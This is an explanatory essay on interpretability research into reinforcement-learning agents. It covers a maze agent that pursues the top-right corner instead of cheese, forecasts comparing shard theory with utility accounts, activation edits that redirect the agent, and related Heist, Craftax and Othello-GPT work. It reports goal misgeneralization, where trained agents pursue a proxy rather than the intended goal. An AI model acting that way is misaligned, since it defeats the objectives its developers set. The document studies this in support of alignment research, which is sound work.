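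The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, so each number it computes depends only on a small patch of the layer below. At every step the network receives the whole maze as a 64-by-64-pixel image, and it has no memory of earlier steps. By the end of training, the agent found the cheese in almost every episode.

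In the test mazes, the cheese can be anywhere. The agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead, which is another case of goal misgeneralization, though less clear-cut than CoinRun. To study the choice, the team looked at decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and you can't tell from the route which one the agent is after.

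The training also differed from CoinRun's in a way that mattered in later arguments. Running to the end of a CoinRun training level always earned the coin, but going to the corner square of a 5-by-5 maze earned nothing unless the cheese was there or on the way. An agent that only sought the corner would therefore have done badly even in training.

### The public forecast

In March 2023, Turner published the questionnaire in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, under the forum name TurnTrout. The team had finished its first round of experiments but had not yet reported them. Turner asked people to answer in public comments and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

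Some questions asked for a description of how the agent would behave, and others for probabilities. One went to the heart of the dispute between frameworks. It offered three accounts of the network's goals, with probabilities that should add up to 1: the network has a "single mesa objective" that it plans over "in some reasonable sense", it has several contextually activated goals, or it has something "weirder" than either. Learned optimization allows for a single objective here, while shard theory suggests several. Five people gave probabilities in the comments:

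| Forecaster | Single mesa-objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had already talked with the team about its results | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected the network to learn several algorithms at once | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| Expected many filters that each push towards the corner | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Expected a hardcoded rule of going up and right | 10% | 20% | 70% |
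| Had studied an agent trained on a related game | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Four of the five forecasters thought a single objective unlikely, but three of those four put at least half their probability on "something weirder", which nobody had defined. The forecaster who gave it 50% explained that models are "kinda cursed" and that their prior is always against people finding the clean structure, even if it's there. The probabilities on this option therefore reflected general pessimism about interpretability as well as any specific rival hypotheses. The question would have been a sharper test without it. If we drop "something weirder" and rescale the other two numbers to total 100%, the four people who gave both put 20%, 14%, 33% and 84% on a single objective.

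The two remaining options weren't clearly mutually exclusive either. A separate question asked whether the team would conclude that the policy combines at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and another the top-right corner. The forecaster who gave 80% to a single mesa-objective gave this 85%. Together, those numbers imply at least a 65% chance that both claims are true.

All six people who predicted the behaviour in words expected the agent to be pulled towards the top right and to have some ability to find cheese that was close by or in a small maze. This is unsurprising, because Langosco and colleagues had already published the basic result and TurnTrout introduced the network as one of that group's goal misgeneralization agents. Since everyone expected this general pattern, it could not count as evidence for one side over the other.

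Forecasters disagreed more about how well the agent's choices would match its critic's estimates of future reward. On the questionnaire, they predicted how often the agent's favourite action at a decision square would also be the one the critic rated highest. One forecaster gave an 85% chance that the two would agree at least three-quarters of the time, and another gave 20%. Turner's team could measure this but left it for a release after that month's results. Scoring the forecasts would have been awkward anyway, because one forecaster had apparently treated the five thresholds as separate bands, giving probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, while others counted everything above each threshold.

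One commenter praised the exercise but asked whether the team had also written down conditional predictions, stating what they expected if a particular assumption held and what they expected if it didn't. The commenter argued that if we know only that a prediction was wrong, we have a lot of freedom to explain the error away while keeping the assumptions we're most attached to. This is Duhem's problem again, and the questionnaire did little about it, since it covered what people expected but not which framework their expectation came from or what they would give up if it failed.

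The team's own predictions might have helped more. Turner promised to post the team's answers in a retrospective, and the team repeated the promise when it published its results. No retrospective appears among the later posts that link to either of those posts. When a forecaster asked for some of the missing figures, Turner replied that the team didn't have answers to every question and had included some to keep readers from guessing its findings. One of the more precise public forecasts therefore went unscored. It gave a 75% chance that, in very large mazes with cheese in the top-left or bottom-right, the agent would reach the cheese within a fixed number of steps less than a third of the time.

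### Which mazes led to cheese

The team reported its first results on 11 March in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), which preceded the paper of the same name. They watched videos of the agent and then tested statistically which features of a maze predicted its choice. Using four distances, they correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would.

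One of the four distances had the opposite effect from what the team expected. Dan Braun warned in the comments that when the variables in a regression are strongly correlated, even the sign of an effect can be misleading. The team agreed and redid the analysis in April. For the follow-up, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of those, so a useful model has to predict the outcome with more than 71.4% accuracy.

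They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Write $D$ for the decision square, $C$ for the cheese and $T$ for the top-right square, and let $d_2$ be distance in a straight line and $d_{\text{path}}$ the number of steps through the maze. The model they settled on has the form

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, d_2(C,T) + \beta_2\, d_{\text{path}}(D,C) + \beta_3\, d_2(D,C).$$

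A negative weight means that the agent is less likely to get the cheese as that distance grows. All three weights came out negative.

They had started with 11 measurements. Six of them beat the 71.4% baseline on their own, and a model with all six reached 84.1%. But only the three distances in the formula kept the same sign when other variables entered or left the model, and the model with just those three reached 82.4%. That removes a bit more than a third of the errors made by always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues report what happens when one distance is left out:

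| Distances in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner (straight line) | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese (steps) | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese (straight line) | 81.7% |
| None, always guess "cheese" | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the top-right corner is by far the most informative variable. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse takes a four-square detour on its way to the corner to get the cheese. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse doesn't take a two-square detour to get it.

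The effect of path length was harder to isolate because the agent chooses each action at random according to the network's probabilities, so a longer path gives it more chances to stray, whatever its goal. One public forecaster had given a 40% chance that any effect of path length would be an artifact of this kind. The team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and measured only the probability of the first step towards the cheese. That probability reliably fell, so path length does seem to influence the decision.

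Mini and colleagues take the success of the three-distance model as evidence that the agent has context-dependent goals rather than a goal "chosen at random". This is fair, but nobody in the dispute thought the goal was random. An agent with a single fixed utility function would also go for the cheese in some mazes and not in others, depending on how far away it was. To distinguish shard theory from the utility-theoretic view, we need a distance that influences the agent but shouldn't influence a utility maximizer.

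### Why a straight line shouldn't matter

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was supposed to play this role. Suppose the agent values the cheese at $v_C$ and the corner at $v_T$, and discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies the value by some $\gamma$ below 1. If the cheese is $n_C$ steps away and the corner $n_T$, the agent should choose the cheese when

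$$\gamma^{n_C} v_C > \gamma^{n_T} v_T, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n_C - n_T < \frac{\ln (v_C/v_T)}{\ln (1/\gamma)}.$$

For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent values the cheese twice as much as the corner, the right-hand side is about 6.6. The agent then goes for the cheese whenever it is at most six steps farther away than the corner. The inequality measures distance only in steps, so cheese just behind a wall, close on the screen but twenty steps away, should attract the agent no more than cheese twenty steps down a straight corridor.

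Shard theory, by contrast, suggests that cheese that looks close on the screen should attract the agent somewhat more, even if the path to it is long. During training, the agent usually collected cheese that was close both on the screen and along the path. Reinforcement strengthened moves towards the cheese in those conditions, so the network could have learned to respond to either kind of closeness, or both.

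Turner and colleagues reported that they had used shard theory to predict this effect, and that "classic" reasoning about reinforcement learning does not predict it. Before the project began, Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment, which was to investigate this effect. The prediction comes closer to distinguishing between the rival frameworks than anything in the CoinRun debate, but the only evidence that the team made it in advance is their own report, because they never published the record of their predictions.

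The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance was fragile. In the first batch of runs, leaving out this distance reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, slightly more than leaving out the number of steps did. But the two distances have a correlation of 0.886, so it's hard to separate their influences. Peli and Alex then ran a second batch of 10,000 mazes and found no loss of accuracy from leaving out the straight-line distance, though their other findings held up. They called this their biggest source of doubt. Editing mazes by hand could have settled the question, as it had for path length, but mazes that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make, and the few attempts gave mixed results. They ended up believing "weakly" in the effect but were very confident about the other two.

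Results from the other agents in the same training project are not much help. Mini and colleagues fitted weights for the three distances separately for 12 of these agents, using about 550 mazes each and a method that sets a weight to exactly zero when its variable improves the fit too little. The weights for path length and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 12. The weight for the straight-line distance to the cheese was zero for three agents, slightly positive for one, barely negative for two and more clearly negative for six.

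Even if the effect of straight-line distance had been robust, shard theory would not have been the only explanation for it. Information in a convolutional network spreads from each patch of the image to its neighbours, layer by layer, so things that are close together on the screen can interact more easily whatever the network's goals are. The forecaster who had already talked with the team expected straight-line distance to matter and distance through the maze not to, partly because the network is convolutional, but was wrong about distance through the maze. The forecaster who expected a hardcoded rule gave a 70% probability that straight-line distance would matter after controlling for other factors, and only 20% that the network had several contextual goals.

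The same forecaster gave a 90% chance that the agent would be more likely to take the cheese when it was closer in a straight line to the top-right square, which became the strongest finding. They gave only about a one-in-three chance that the decision square's own closeness to the corner would have the same effect. The forecaster predicted the statistics well, even though they thought the shard-theoretic description would probably be wrong.

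In a footnote to the April follow-up, Peli and Alex wrote that the main thing Turner would have changed about the March post was its presentation of the weak distance effect as a headline result. But Mini and colleagues repeated the claim in the main text of the October paper, concluding that the agent's pursuit of cheese is "perceptually activated" by visual closeness. They are more cautious in the appendix. There they also state that the conclusions held on a second dataset, but they don't mention that the effect of straight-line distance to the cheese had disappeared in the April replication.

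### A utility function that might fit

The strongest finding is still a problem for the simplest utility function, in which the cheese has a fixed value and the agent only discounts for time. Under that function, the cheese should be as attractive in the middle of the maze as near the corner, provided the two path lengths stay the same. The mouse that refused a two-square detour doesn't fit this prediction well.

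Peli and Alex offered their opponents a better candidate. On each turn, the agent receives more value the closer it is to the top right. Sharing a square with the cheese adds a constant value, the agent discounts the future, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. One way to write this is

$$U = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \left( \frac{1}{1 + d(s_t, T)} + c \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_t = C] \right),$$

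where $s_t$ is the agent's square at time $t$, $c$ is the value of the cheese, and the last factor is 1 when the agent is on the cheese and 0 otherwise. If the cheese is near the corner, the agent expects to enjoy both kinds of value at once. If it is far from the corner, going there means giving up turns near the corner, and a long path delays the reward as well. This accounts for both of the effects they were confident about.

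They were "somewhat skeptical" that such a function would survive a careful comparison with the data, but wrote that it deserved a fair test. They didn't make that comparison. The function doesn't depend on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, so an effect of that distance on the agent's behavior would have been the best reason to reject it. Without that effect, the case against a fairly simple utility function is much weaker than it appeared in the March post.

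Their method of selecting variables may also have been unfair to the utility-theoretic view. In the inequality above, the agent compares two path lengths, so a more distant corner should make it more likely to choose the cheese. The fourth distance in the March analysis fit this prediction, since the mouse went for the cheese more often when the decision square was farther from the corner region. Turner and colleagues had expected the reverse, reasoning that a mouse far from the corner is in a situation less like those in which training rewarded it for pursuing cheese. A commenter pointed out that effort could explain the result, just as it explains why the mouse is less likely to go for distant cheese.

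The April follow-up dismissed this fourth distance as a statistical artifact because it predicted nothing by itself and its sign flipped when other distances were added to the model. But an agent that compares two distances can produce that pattern. Both paths tend to be longer in larger mazes, so the distance to the corner may predict little until we hold the distance to the cheese fixed. The effect may still be an artifact, especially since the variable was a straight-line distance rather than a number of steps. A regression on the difference between the two path lengths would have been a more direct test, but the team didn't report one.

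Peli and Alex had two further reasons for preferring a shard-like description. They suspected that the agent was dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities within a single maze change as it moves around. They also thought that if it was consistent, its utility function would have to mix properties of the maze so strangely that a description in terms of competing influences would be shorter and more natural. They conceded that statistics about a single decision square can't settle the first point, since showing a change in priorities requires at least two positions in the same maze. To test the second point, someone would have to write down both descriptions and compare how compact they are and how well they predict. So far only the three-distance regression exists, and it came from neither framework.

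The agent's behaviour also led Turner and colleagues to revise their shard-theoretic account. They had expected at least two goals, cheese and the top-right corner, and had dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later called this dismissal a mistake, because the mouse settled well below the top-right region in several mazes, and concluded that its goals were richer than those two. Because the theory didn't fix the number of shards in advance, its proponents can account for any unexpected stopping place by adding another shard.

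### Was the agent "selected for" reward?

In a comment on the results, Turner also argued that the maze agent is evidence against the common habit of talking as though training selects the policies that earn the most reward and inductive biases only break ties. The trained agent doesn't reliably go to the cheese or the corner. If reward took priority over inductive biases, training with cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese, because going to the corner often earns nothing.

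Langosco and colleagues had argued that when several goals earn full reward in training, we can't tell which one the agent will learn. Turner accepted this for the agent trained with cheese always in the top-right square, which learned to go to that square. In the 5-by-5 setting, however, the goal "go to the top-right region" doesn't earn full reward, because it doesn't specify what the mouse does once it gets there. Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, none of which maximizes reward on its own, and that this falsified the "extremely confident versions" of the selection view. Turner added that shard theory predicts such outcomes "moderately strongly (but not perfectly)".

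The commenter replied, "Does anyone do this?" They argued that if reward always took priority over inductive biases, training would basically always produce a network that memorized its training data, and they had never seen anyone predict that. It seemed clear to them that inductive biases do more than break ties.

Someone who did hold the strict view could also reply that Turner's argument concerns goals, while the view as Turner first described it concerns policies. In the training mazes, a policy of heading for the corner and taking any cheese nearby can earn full reward, as can a policy of always going straight to the cheese, and inductive bias could favour the first. The trained agent did reach the cheese in practically every training episode. The result therefore counts against the idea that every goal a network learns must maximize training reward by itself, but not against the idea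 that training selects whole policies that maximize reward.

None of the six people who described the agent's behaviour in the questionnaire predicted that the mouse would always go to the cheese. If there were confident believers in selection, they hadn't made a forecast that the result could refute.

### The bet on DreamerV3

A critic of the April follow-up argued that the agent was too weak for us to learn much from it about how smarter agents make decisions. The critic asked whether a larger network with a different architecture might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, and predicted that as performance improves, it will become simpler and more accurate to describe the system as a consequentialist cheese-finder than in terms of shards. The critic expected this to happen at or below human-level capability in general, not just at mazes.

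One member of the team replied that the network was easily strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer. Even the agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. The team member agreed that a convolutional network was unlikely to learn explicit search, which is awkward to represent in one, but doubted that anyone would have called this network too weak before seeing the results. They also denied that shards and consequences were opposites. They used "utility-theoretic" to mean searching for whatever best serves one objective that stays fixed across situations, and an agent can choose actions by modelling their consequences without doing that.

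The critic then proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes, with the cheese in the same 5-by-5 region, and counting how often it found the cheese in the test mazes. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an actor network, a critic network and a network that models the environment, whose internal state the actor uses. The code for both the algorithm and the task was public. The critic expected the new agent to learn faster and to beat the original agent's 69%, and offered to bet or to put up a small bounty.

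Their expectations were as follows:

| Result in test mazes | Critic | Team member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in more than 69% | Expected | Would not be surprising |
| Cheese in more than 90% | Even odds | Would be "somewhat surprised" |
| Cheese in more than 99% | 1 to 4, or 20% | Would be "very surprised" |

Only the critic gave odds. The team member offered to read more about the algorithm and then give odds too, if the critic thought they disagreed enough to bet, but the exchange ended without the team member giving any. If the team member's "somewhat surprised" means a probability of about one in four, a score above 90% would have favoured the critic's view by only two to one. A score above 99% could have been stronger evidence, but the critic didn't expect one either.

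It's also unclear how much either of them would have had to concede. The team member said that no result would much help or hurt shard theory as applied to language models, and that the story would be substantially different if DreamerV3 used its model to plan while acting. The critic replied that DreamerV3 does no tree search when it acts. It would have been good to settle that auxiliary assumption in writing before a run, but nobody in the discussion reported running the experiment.

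They also disagreed about the training mazes. The critic predicted that a slight change to the training, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner as well, would remove the odd behaviour and leave a pure cheese-finder. The team member expected many slight changes not to do this, but agreed that letting the cheese appear in any of 25 random squares across the maze had a good chance of producing something closer to a pure cheese-finder. That is a substantial concession, since this change would rearrange the possible cheese positions without increasing their number.

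The critic predicted that the agent from the 15-by-15 region would find the cheese more than 95% of the time. The team member replied "Nice prediction!" and pointed to a chart that Langosco and colleagues had already published, though a few videos still showed that agent missing the cheese. The critic then asked what shard theory predicts an agent trained with cheese in both right-hand corners would do in mazes where it fails to find any. The team member leaned towards a path that ends far to the right and either high or low, but didn't know whether the agent would have learned one shard for going right, a separate shard for each corner, or something else.

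## Editing the maze agent: a changed goal or a changed belief?

Turner's team could not tell from the mouse's routes what its goals were, so they also looked inside the network. In early 2023 they found two ways to redirect the mouse without retraining the network. One edit makes the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, and the other often makes it head for a square the experimenter chooses. The team described these as edits to the agent's goals. Some readers thought the edits only changed the network's information about where the cheese is, which would make them more like changes to a belief.

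### Subtracting the cheese

For the first edit, the team ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse on its starting square in both. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network, subtracted those for the image without cheese from those for the image with it, and called the difference the cheese vector.

Their example uses an imaginary network with only two activations at that point. If the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Suppose the mouse later stands on a square where the activations would normally be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector makes them (−1, −1), and the rest of the network computes an action from those numbers.

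The real layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, so the real vector has 32,768 entries. In a simplified version of the notation that Mini and colleagues use, the edit is

$$v = A(c, s_0) - A(\varnothing, s_0), \qquad A'(c, s) = A(c, s) + \alpha v,$$

where $A(c, s)$ stands for the activations with cheese in the maze and the mouse on square $s$, $\varnothing$ means no cheese, and $s_0$ is the starting square. Subtracting the vector means setting $\alpha$ to −1. On the starting square this gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. On other squares it may not, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is.

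Across 100 mazes, the edit lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent instead, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the network.

The team first guessed that the vector carried a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but it did almost nothing. Peli Grietzer then suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image. Adding it would then have little effect, because it would signal cheese where the network already detects it. Under the first hypothesis, the vector should also work in any other maze, but under Grietzer's it should work only if the cheese is in about the same place. The vector worked in other mazes only when the cheese was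 within about two squares of its original position, as Grietzer's hypothesis predicts.

A reader of the results also thought that the agent stops seeing the cheese. The reader pointed out that subtracting the difference between the images with and without cheese would delete the cheese from the picture, and that the same subtraction should work at later layers for as long as the network is mostly decoding the image. The layer where it stops working would then be where the agent starts planning its moves. This is a good test, but Mini and colleagues apply the vector at only one layer.

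The team ran another test of the blindness hypothesis. If subtraction only hides the cheese, the edited agent in a maze with cheese should behave just like the unedited agent in the same maze without it. The two behaved practically identically in some mazes but differently in a few, and the team concluded in its March post that the edited agent does not simply act as if it can't see the cheese. But in October, Mini and colleagues wrote that subtraction "probably" removes the ability to see cheese at a location, and they treated this as an important approximation that leaves something out.

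The exceptions are weak evidence against blindness, because the subtraction is only sometimes exact. Halfway through the network, the cheese influences only the activations near its position in the image. If the mouse and the starting square are both too far from the cheese to influence any of the same activations, the subtraction restores the no-cheese values exactly. Otherwise it can leave a residue. Mini and colleagues illustrate one exception, a maze of only 5 by 5 squares, where everything is close together.

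### Moving the signal in channel 55

Grietzer found the second edit's target by looking through the channels that the cheese vector affected. Channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere, and the positive patch moved when the cheese did. The team identified eleven such channels among the 128 by eye. Setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese and had no other visible effect.

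Turner had a hunch that moving the positive activations would move the mouse, but tried it before recording a prediction. The edit sets one activation, at the position matching the chosen square, to +5.5, compared with the roughly 0.6 that real cheese normally produces. The mouse then often goes to the chosen square and ignores the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted every square of a maze in turn, and calculated

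$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$ on the shortest path, and $t$ is the number of steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

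These figures are typical probabilities per step, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without straying only about 1.3% of the time. The figures are also averages over squares with widely different values. With edits to seven of the channels, the measure was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top-right corner, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route.

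One of the public forecasters asked how often an edit could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of the largest mazes. Turner gave off-the-cuff estimates of about 50% for the top-left and 14% for the bottom-right, using about eleven activations. The team had not run the statistics.

Mini and colleagues also tested what the eleven channels carry by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a replacement from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, these replacements changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was somewhere else. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information. The replacements are also better evidence of how the network normally works than the +5.5 edit, because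 the replacement values come from real mazes.

### What would count as a goal?

The question of what to call such a signal had already come up in the team's questionnaire, which asked about an activation representing where the agent was "trying" to go, such that changing the activation would change where the agent went. One forecaster asked whether detecting the cheese in the early layers counted, and answered 99% if it did, but 15% for a signal just before the network's final layers. Channel 55 is about halfway through the network, so it isn't obvious which forecast to score the result against.

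After the results came out, a reader asked why the team considered channel 55 part of a "cheese-seeking motivation" when it could simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's model of where the cheese is, not its motivation.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a place, which depends on where the cheese is if there is any. On this view, a motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, and a signal for the cheese's location can be one of those parts. Finding only a location signal where one expected a motive may feel odd, but Turner thought people should get used to it.

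The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler operations, but still objected that editing beliefs won't give reliable control over an agent that makes complicated plans. For example, no false belief about the position of some red balls will reliably make it put them in a blue basket. The reader would reserve the word "values" for whatever parts of an agent do allow that kind of control. Turner agreed that belief edits wouldn't scale in this way, and said the project's main aim was to understand how training builds motivations.

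By the end, the two agreed on what the edit does to the mouse and on its limits for more capable agents. They still disagreed about which parts of the computation should be called "motivation", and further experiments on channel 55 would not settle that question.

Still, some of the results are easier to explain if the edit changes where the cheese appears to be and leaves the mouse's response to cheese alone. The mouse often ignores a target far from the top-right corner, just as it ignores real cheese there. An edit that gave the mouse a new goal of reaching the chosen square should have worked better in such places. The paper calls these channels "goal representations", which is defensible on Turner's definition, but a reader who makes the ordinary distinction between goals and beliefs could easily take the term to mean more.

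The team also had a testable suspicion that each channel starts a slightly different cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions, rather than just copying the same location signal. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 mattered only in certain parts of the maze. Separate cheese-seeking computations would fit shard theory well. But the team did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels, and a single decision process could also receive several uneven copies of one location signal.

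A later experiment with the same agent in mazes without walls shows why the distinction can be useful. Probes on the activations in most layers detected almost without error whether the maze contained cheese, but the cheese changed the mouse's movements only when it was fairly close. So the network can encode the cheese's presence without this affecting where the mouse goes. This fits the idea of a context-dependent influence, although a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

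The distinction between a changed goal and a changed belief is harder to draw closer to the network's output. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, where high activation goes with moving up. In mazes like those in training, up was almost always the way to the cheese when activation was high. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the cases with high activation, but it usually missed the cheese. Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%, in a sample of 1,000 with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The channel could be described as a mistaken belief that the cheese is up or as an urge to go up. Both would have led to the same moves in training, and the intervention doesn't favour either description.

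Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more generally that neither watching behaviour nor probing internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, researchers could still compare predictions about each edit's effects but shouldn't expect the results to identify the agent's true goal.

### The top-right vector

A vector for the corner might seem a better candidate for a changed goal, since the corner contains no object for the network to see. Turner found one after a sceptical colleague said the maze agent should have more than one such vector if the method was any good. Turner agreed, and would have become much more pessimistic about the method if a day's work had produced nothing. The first idea worked, though Turner had given it a 30% chance.

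Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the corner of the grid. Turner therefore added such a path to a copy of a maze and subtracted the network's activations on the original from its activations on the copy. Adding this top-right vector sends the mouse to the corner in several mazes where it would otherwise stop short. The vector often works in other mazes too, and the team could get both effects at once by adding it and subtracting the cheese vector.

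Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for reaching the corner, and that adding the top-right vector raises it. But subtracting the vector doesn't make the mouse avoid the corner, which their view has trouble explaining. Grietzer's explanation of the cheese vector would also explain this result. Adding the top-right vector may make the network respond as if there were an open path at a certain place in the image, so subtracting it would do little where there was no such path.

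One of Turner's results supports this. A top-right vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the centre of a large one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image, so their top-right corners are near its centre. A signal tied to a place in the image would send the mouse there, but a general desire to go to the top right should not.

Turner also predicted, with 80% confidence, that the cheese vector would clearly work on at least 7 of the 14 other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on every agent that ever went out of its way for cheese, although one case was ambiguous. This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to one trained network. It doesn't help show whether the edit changes belief or motivation, since an edit that only hid the cheese from the agent should also work on every agent that responds to cheese.

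### Is there a search to retarget?

The channel 55 edit resembles a proposal John Wentworth had made in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He suggested finding an AI system's internal search process and its internal concept of what we want, such as the user's intention, then setting the search to pursue that concept. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". The system's learned objective would then no longer differ from the intended one, though people would still have to choose the right target.

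The proposal assumes that the system's concepts correspond well enough to human ones and that the system contains a general search process that accepts different targets. A commenter doubted the second assumption because search takes a lot of computation compared with rules of thumb. If a system considers only ten plans, how it selects those ten matters more than how it chooses among them, so changing the criterion for that final choice might achieve little.

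Wentworth answered that in a maze, the straight-line distance to a target, ignoring walls, is a rough guide for a search and works for any target. A system could therefore have efficient rules of thumb without tying them to one goal. After a long exchange, the commenter accepted that a trained system could plausibly be built around a general search that calls itself on smaller problems, and that the efficiency objection didn't clearly apply to it. They still expected real systems to rely more on specialized rules. The example also bears on the dispute over straight-line distance in the cheese maze. An agent that used this guide and had to stop searching early might also favour cheese that is close in a straight line, so even a robust effect would not have ruled out search.

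The maze edits don't show that the mouse's network contains such a search. A general path-finder that takes a target as input should reach most squares about equally well, but the edits worked much less well for squares far from the usual route. The edits changed one input to a process that the maze study hadn't identified. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) points out that earlier work on games, including the maze study, found representations without working out the algorithm the network had learned.

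There is better evidence of planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent whose internal plan sometimes sends two boxes to the same target. The agent then revises the plan to send one elsewhere, which suggests that it can evaluate the consequences of its actions. But according to *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, the game makes it infeasible to redirect that planning toward a different goal.

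The same write-up reports a direct attempt at Wentworth's proposal in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes could predict the agent's next achievement or item from its activations, but probes on the raw observations did about as well, and using the activation probes' directions as steering vectors did not give the agent new goals. Changing weights worked better. The experimenter retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to match the retrained copy. The write-up concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which it compares to shards, and no general long-term reasoning to redirect. This gives shard theory some support, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it against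 a rival forecast.

### Three keys and a gem

In 2026, a master's project at the University of Cape Town extended the maze work to Heist, a game in which an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, so this agent did not have separate channels for each object like the cheese channels in the earlier work.

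This led to a very crude edit. The researchers put the four objects in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so that the agent could go straight to any of them. They then added one constant to every activation in a layer:

| Constant added to the last convolutional layer | Object the agent collected first |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key in 93% of runs |
| +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key in 52% |

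The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise to near zero. Adding a positive constant to the activations would therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. The researchers tested this by holding the activations in three arms at zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of tests. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the same arms, so the edit acted on places rather than particular objects.

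The argument about belief and motivation could recur here, because the edit can be described as making the agent want the green key or as making it register the blue key as collected. The proposed mechanism supports the belief description for the positive constant. It explains the effect of the negative constant less well, and the researchers were unsure why that constant led the agent to the red key.

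The researchers also warn that many of their edits push activations outside the normal range. Most of the successful edits to single channels needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, and these edits may work through a different mechanism from the one the network uses when it chooses a target itself. The channel 55 edit has the same weakness, because it uses roughly nine times the normal value. Holding a region at zero is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

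One maze agent had dedicated goal channels, but the Heist result makes it risky to expect them in other agents. The researchers suggest that networks with several objectives may represent them differently from networks with one. They could be right, but their network also had 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, and they trained it on an unlimited supply of levels. Training the smaller network on the cheese mazes, or the larger one on Heist, would help show which difference matters.

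## Othello-GPT: is the board stored linearly?

Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The dispute over it was narrower than the one over the maze agent, and concerned whether the network represents the board linearly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that the network keeps track of the board, and concluded that it does so in a nonlinear form. If they were right, the linear representation hypothesis had failed in a simple, well-controlled case. Five months later, another researcher found a linear representation in the same network.

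### A game without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black goes first. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and every disc it traps changes colour. If Black opens at E3, the white disc at E4 lies between black discs at E3 and E5, so it turns black. If White then plays D3, the black disc at D4 turns white. Lines can be long or diagonal, so a move can change discs far away. A disc can change colour many times in one game.

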